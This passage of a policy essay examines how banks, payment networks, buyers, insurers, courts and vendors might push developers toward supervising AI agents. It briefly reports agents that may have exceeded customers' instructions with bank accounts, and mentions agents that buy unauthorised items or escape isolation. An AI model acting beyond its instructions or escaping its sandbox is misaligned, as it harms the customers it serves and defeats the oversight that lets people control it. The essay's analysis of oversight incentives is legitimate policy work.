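Banks have already begun to act. Mills's *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported on 22 October that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts, and that banks including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were hurrying to contain the risk. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that some agents may have exceeded their customers' instructions, although Reuters could not immediately verify this. PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that Royal Bank of Canada decided the same month to block outside agents from its online banking because of fraud risks.

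Chrome's warning gave site owners a reason to get a certificate, because any site could avoid the warning by getting one. A bank that refuses every outside agent gives developers no similar reason to add logs or permission limits. To give them one, the bank would have to state the conditions an agent must meet to be let in.

Some websites block agents for commercial reasons or by mistake, regardless of how well anyone supervises the agents. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) summarises a report that Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data and that Delta stops agents from booking tickets. Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements, but only for websites new to its service. Search engines can still read those pages. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) explains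 that websites sometimes block a customer's agent because they mistake it for a program that copies their content.

A gatekeeper can check an agent's identity. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a system in which the platform running an agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request, and Cloudflare verifies it. A bank could automatically refuse agents whose requests are unsigned. But the signature identifies the platform, not the person who gave the instructions, and it doesn't show whether anyone is monitoring the agent.

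Payment cards could also impose simple permission limits. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes cards for agents that cover a single purchase or a recurring budget. These cards limit the damage, but an agent can still buy something the company never authorised while staying within its spending limit.

Gatekeepers are also divided. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that shop with a customer's card number, but that agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. A customer who wants an agent to shop can therefore use another card. Visa and Mastercard would be closer to Chrome's position, because they could put one rule into their contracts with every bank and shop, as they did with card security. They would profit from agents' purchases, so they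 have a reason to set conditions rather than ban agents.

### A free tool

Let's Encrypt succeeded because one free program could serve almost any website. The nearest equivalent for agents would be a free sandbox that works with every major product. Willison's prototypes are a start, and AI companies could pay for a shared version. Technology companies helped fund Let's Encrypt in the same way. The AI companies would gain customers who consider agents too risky.

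Permission limits suit this route less well. A certificate authority needs to know only a site's name, while Noyan's model needed 500 labelled tasks from one company. A common format for declaring permissions would help. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that each agent add-on could declare the permissions it needs, as phone apps do. IronClaw, one of the agents the paper discusses, currently offers only four broad permissions.

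Noyan's results suggest that monitoring need not depend on the agent's vendor, since the small model matched Haiku's overall accuracy and can run on a company's own computers. But recognising a harmful action in the middle of a long task is harder than predicting permissions, so an independent monitor might need a much stronger model to do it.

A free tool also does not remove the cost of setting it up and fixing whatever it breaks. In the illustration, these account for $5 of the sandbox's $6.67.

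### A large buyer

The US government is the most obvious buyer to require agent oversight, because it could add NIST's planned controls for agents to the security approval that its cloud suppliers already need. Large hospitals and banks could put similar terms in their own contracts, and they have a direct interest in doing so because they bear much of the loss if a supplier's agent goes wrong.

Contracts work best for measures that an auditor can inspect, and it is much harder to write one that requires someone to pay attention. An auditor can confirm, for example, that an agent has its own account, that it cannot alter its logs, and that an operator can cut off its access within a minute.

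Such contracts could draw on the Singapore Consensus, which asks developers to check each action before an agent takes it, deployers to require fresh authorisation for anything outside the task, and cloud platforms to provide restricted environments. But NIST's controls are unfinished, and a supplier could offer the stricter version only to government customers, as the federal HTTPS rule applied only to government websites.

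### Insurers and courts

In theory, an insurer could close the gap in the illustration by charging a company more if its agent has no sandbox. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt this will happen, arguing that most cyber insurers set prices by revenue and industry because they have been unable to assess a company's security properly. For example, a customer might truthfully say that it uses multi-factor login but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

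Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful and credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor login standard. The two accounts can be reconciled because insurers can make a specific measure a condition of cover even if they price the policy crudely. That worked for multi-factor login, which an applicant either has or lacks, but it would work less well for the quality of supervision.

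Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS says insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards they describe exist. A few insurers do ask about safeguards. Beazley's underwriters, for example, ask structured questions about how an applicant governs its AI before they offer cover. But policies made for AI pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

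Better records could make more insurance cover possible. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from what an agent has actually done and where a company uses it. An insurer that priced policies this way would give customers a reason to keep good logs. The insurer would also have a reason to require approval for expensive actions, since it pays when they go wrong.

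Courts face a different obstacle because software companies still disclaim liability in contracts that customers have little power to negotiate, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains. Product makers did the same until courts stopped enforcing such terms. Ordinary damages also lose their deterrent effect when a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, because it cannot pay more than it has. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* therefore proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm a company has caused. A court could award these after a smaller accident, before the company causes one it cannot pay for.

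### Vendors protecting themselves

A company that runs many customers' agents on its servers has the same incentive that led AWS to isolate its Lambda customers from one another. An agent that escaped could expose other customers and damage the whole business, so the company has good reason to pay for isolation and monitoring. It also controls the servers and can change them without asking customers to do anything.

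The incentive is weaker when the agent runs on a customer's laptop. A mistake usually harms the customer or someone the customer deals with, and the vendor can argue that its contract limits its liability. Vendors will still adopt measures that make the product more pleasant to use, as Anthropic did with auto mode.

Companies can also protect themselves by shifting losses to others. In November 2026 Wells Fargo updated its terms to tell customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Anderson's cash-machine comparison suggests that this could backfire, because a bank that can blame the customer has less reason to prevent fraud. CSIS describes a similar shift by AI vendors, which cap their own liability and leave the rest to the businesses that use their products and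 ultimately to consumers.

### Three forecasts

The case for early adoption rests on private incentives. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare AI insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* forecasts that large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030. Webster (2026), in *Why AI Agents Will Live or Die on Permission*, expects that the agents that last will be those that businesses invite in. If so, developers would have to meet the conditions that banks and shops set, even without a law or disaster.

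Trout and colleagues have a stake in this forecast, because Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures agents, and Trout consults for it. Their argument still gets some support from the banks, several of which restricted agents within months without waiting for a large theft. But the best precedent, multi-factor login, is less encouraging, since insurers became strict about it only after ransomware claims had cost them a great deal.

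That history is the main evidence for the view that only serious harm will bring change. Schwarcz and Wolff recount that the US government hoped in 2012 that insurers would spread good security practices. Insurers never gathered the necessary data, and a sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California's first law on data breaches. Birkland's research on disasters also supports this view.

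Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to set rules in advance because they doubt that liability and insurance will work. They do not conclude that a disaster is necessary. The cyber insurers responded to many separate claims, each too small to be a national disaster. A steady run of costly mistakes by agents could have the same effect, though people would still be harmed.

Others worry about acting too soon. CSIS argues that technology has often made federal rules obsolete by the time they became law. It also wants officials to intervene before insurers' exclusions become standard wording. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many approval prompts lead people to approve them without thinking. A law requiring a person to approve every action could therefore result in very little supervision, even though every click is recorded. The password rules that OMB told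 federal agencies to drop in 2022 may be a similar case.

This is a good argument against mandating a particular kind of prompt, but it is weaker against requiring logs or a way to stop an agent, because both would be useful under almost any design. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators will make mistakes and suggest starting with audits, tests and compulsory reports of harm. These reports would show which failures are common before regulators have to decide which safeguard to require.
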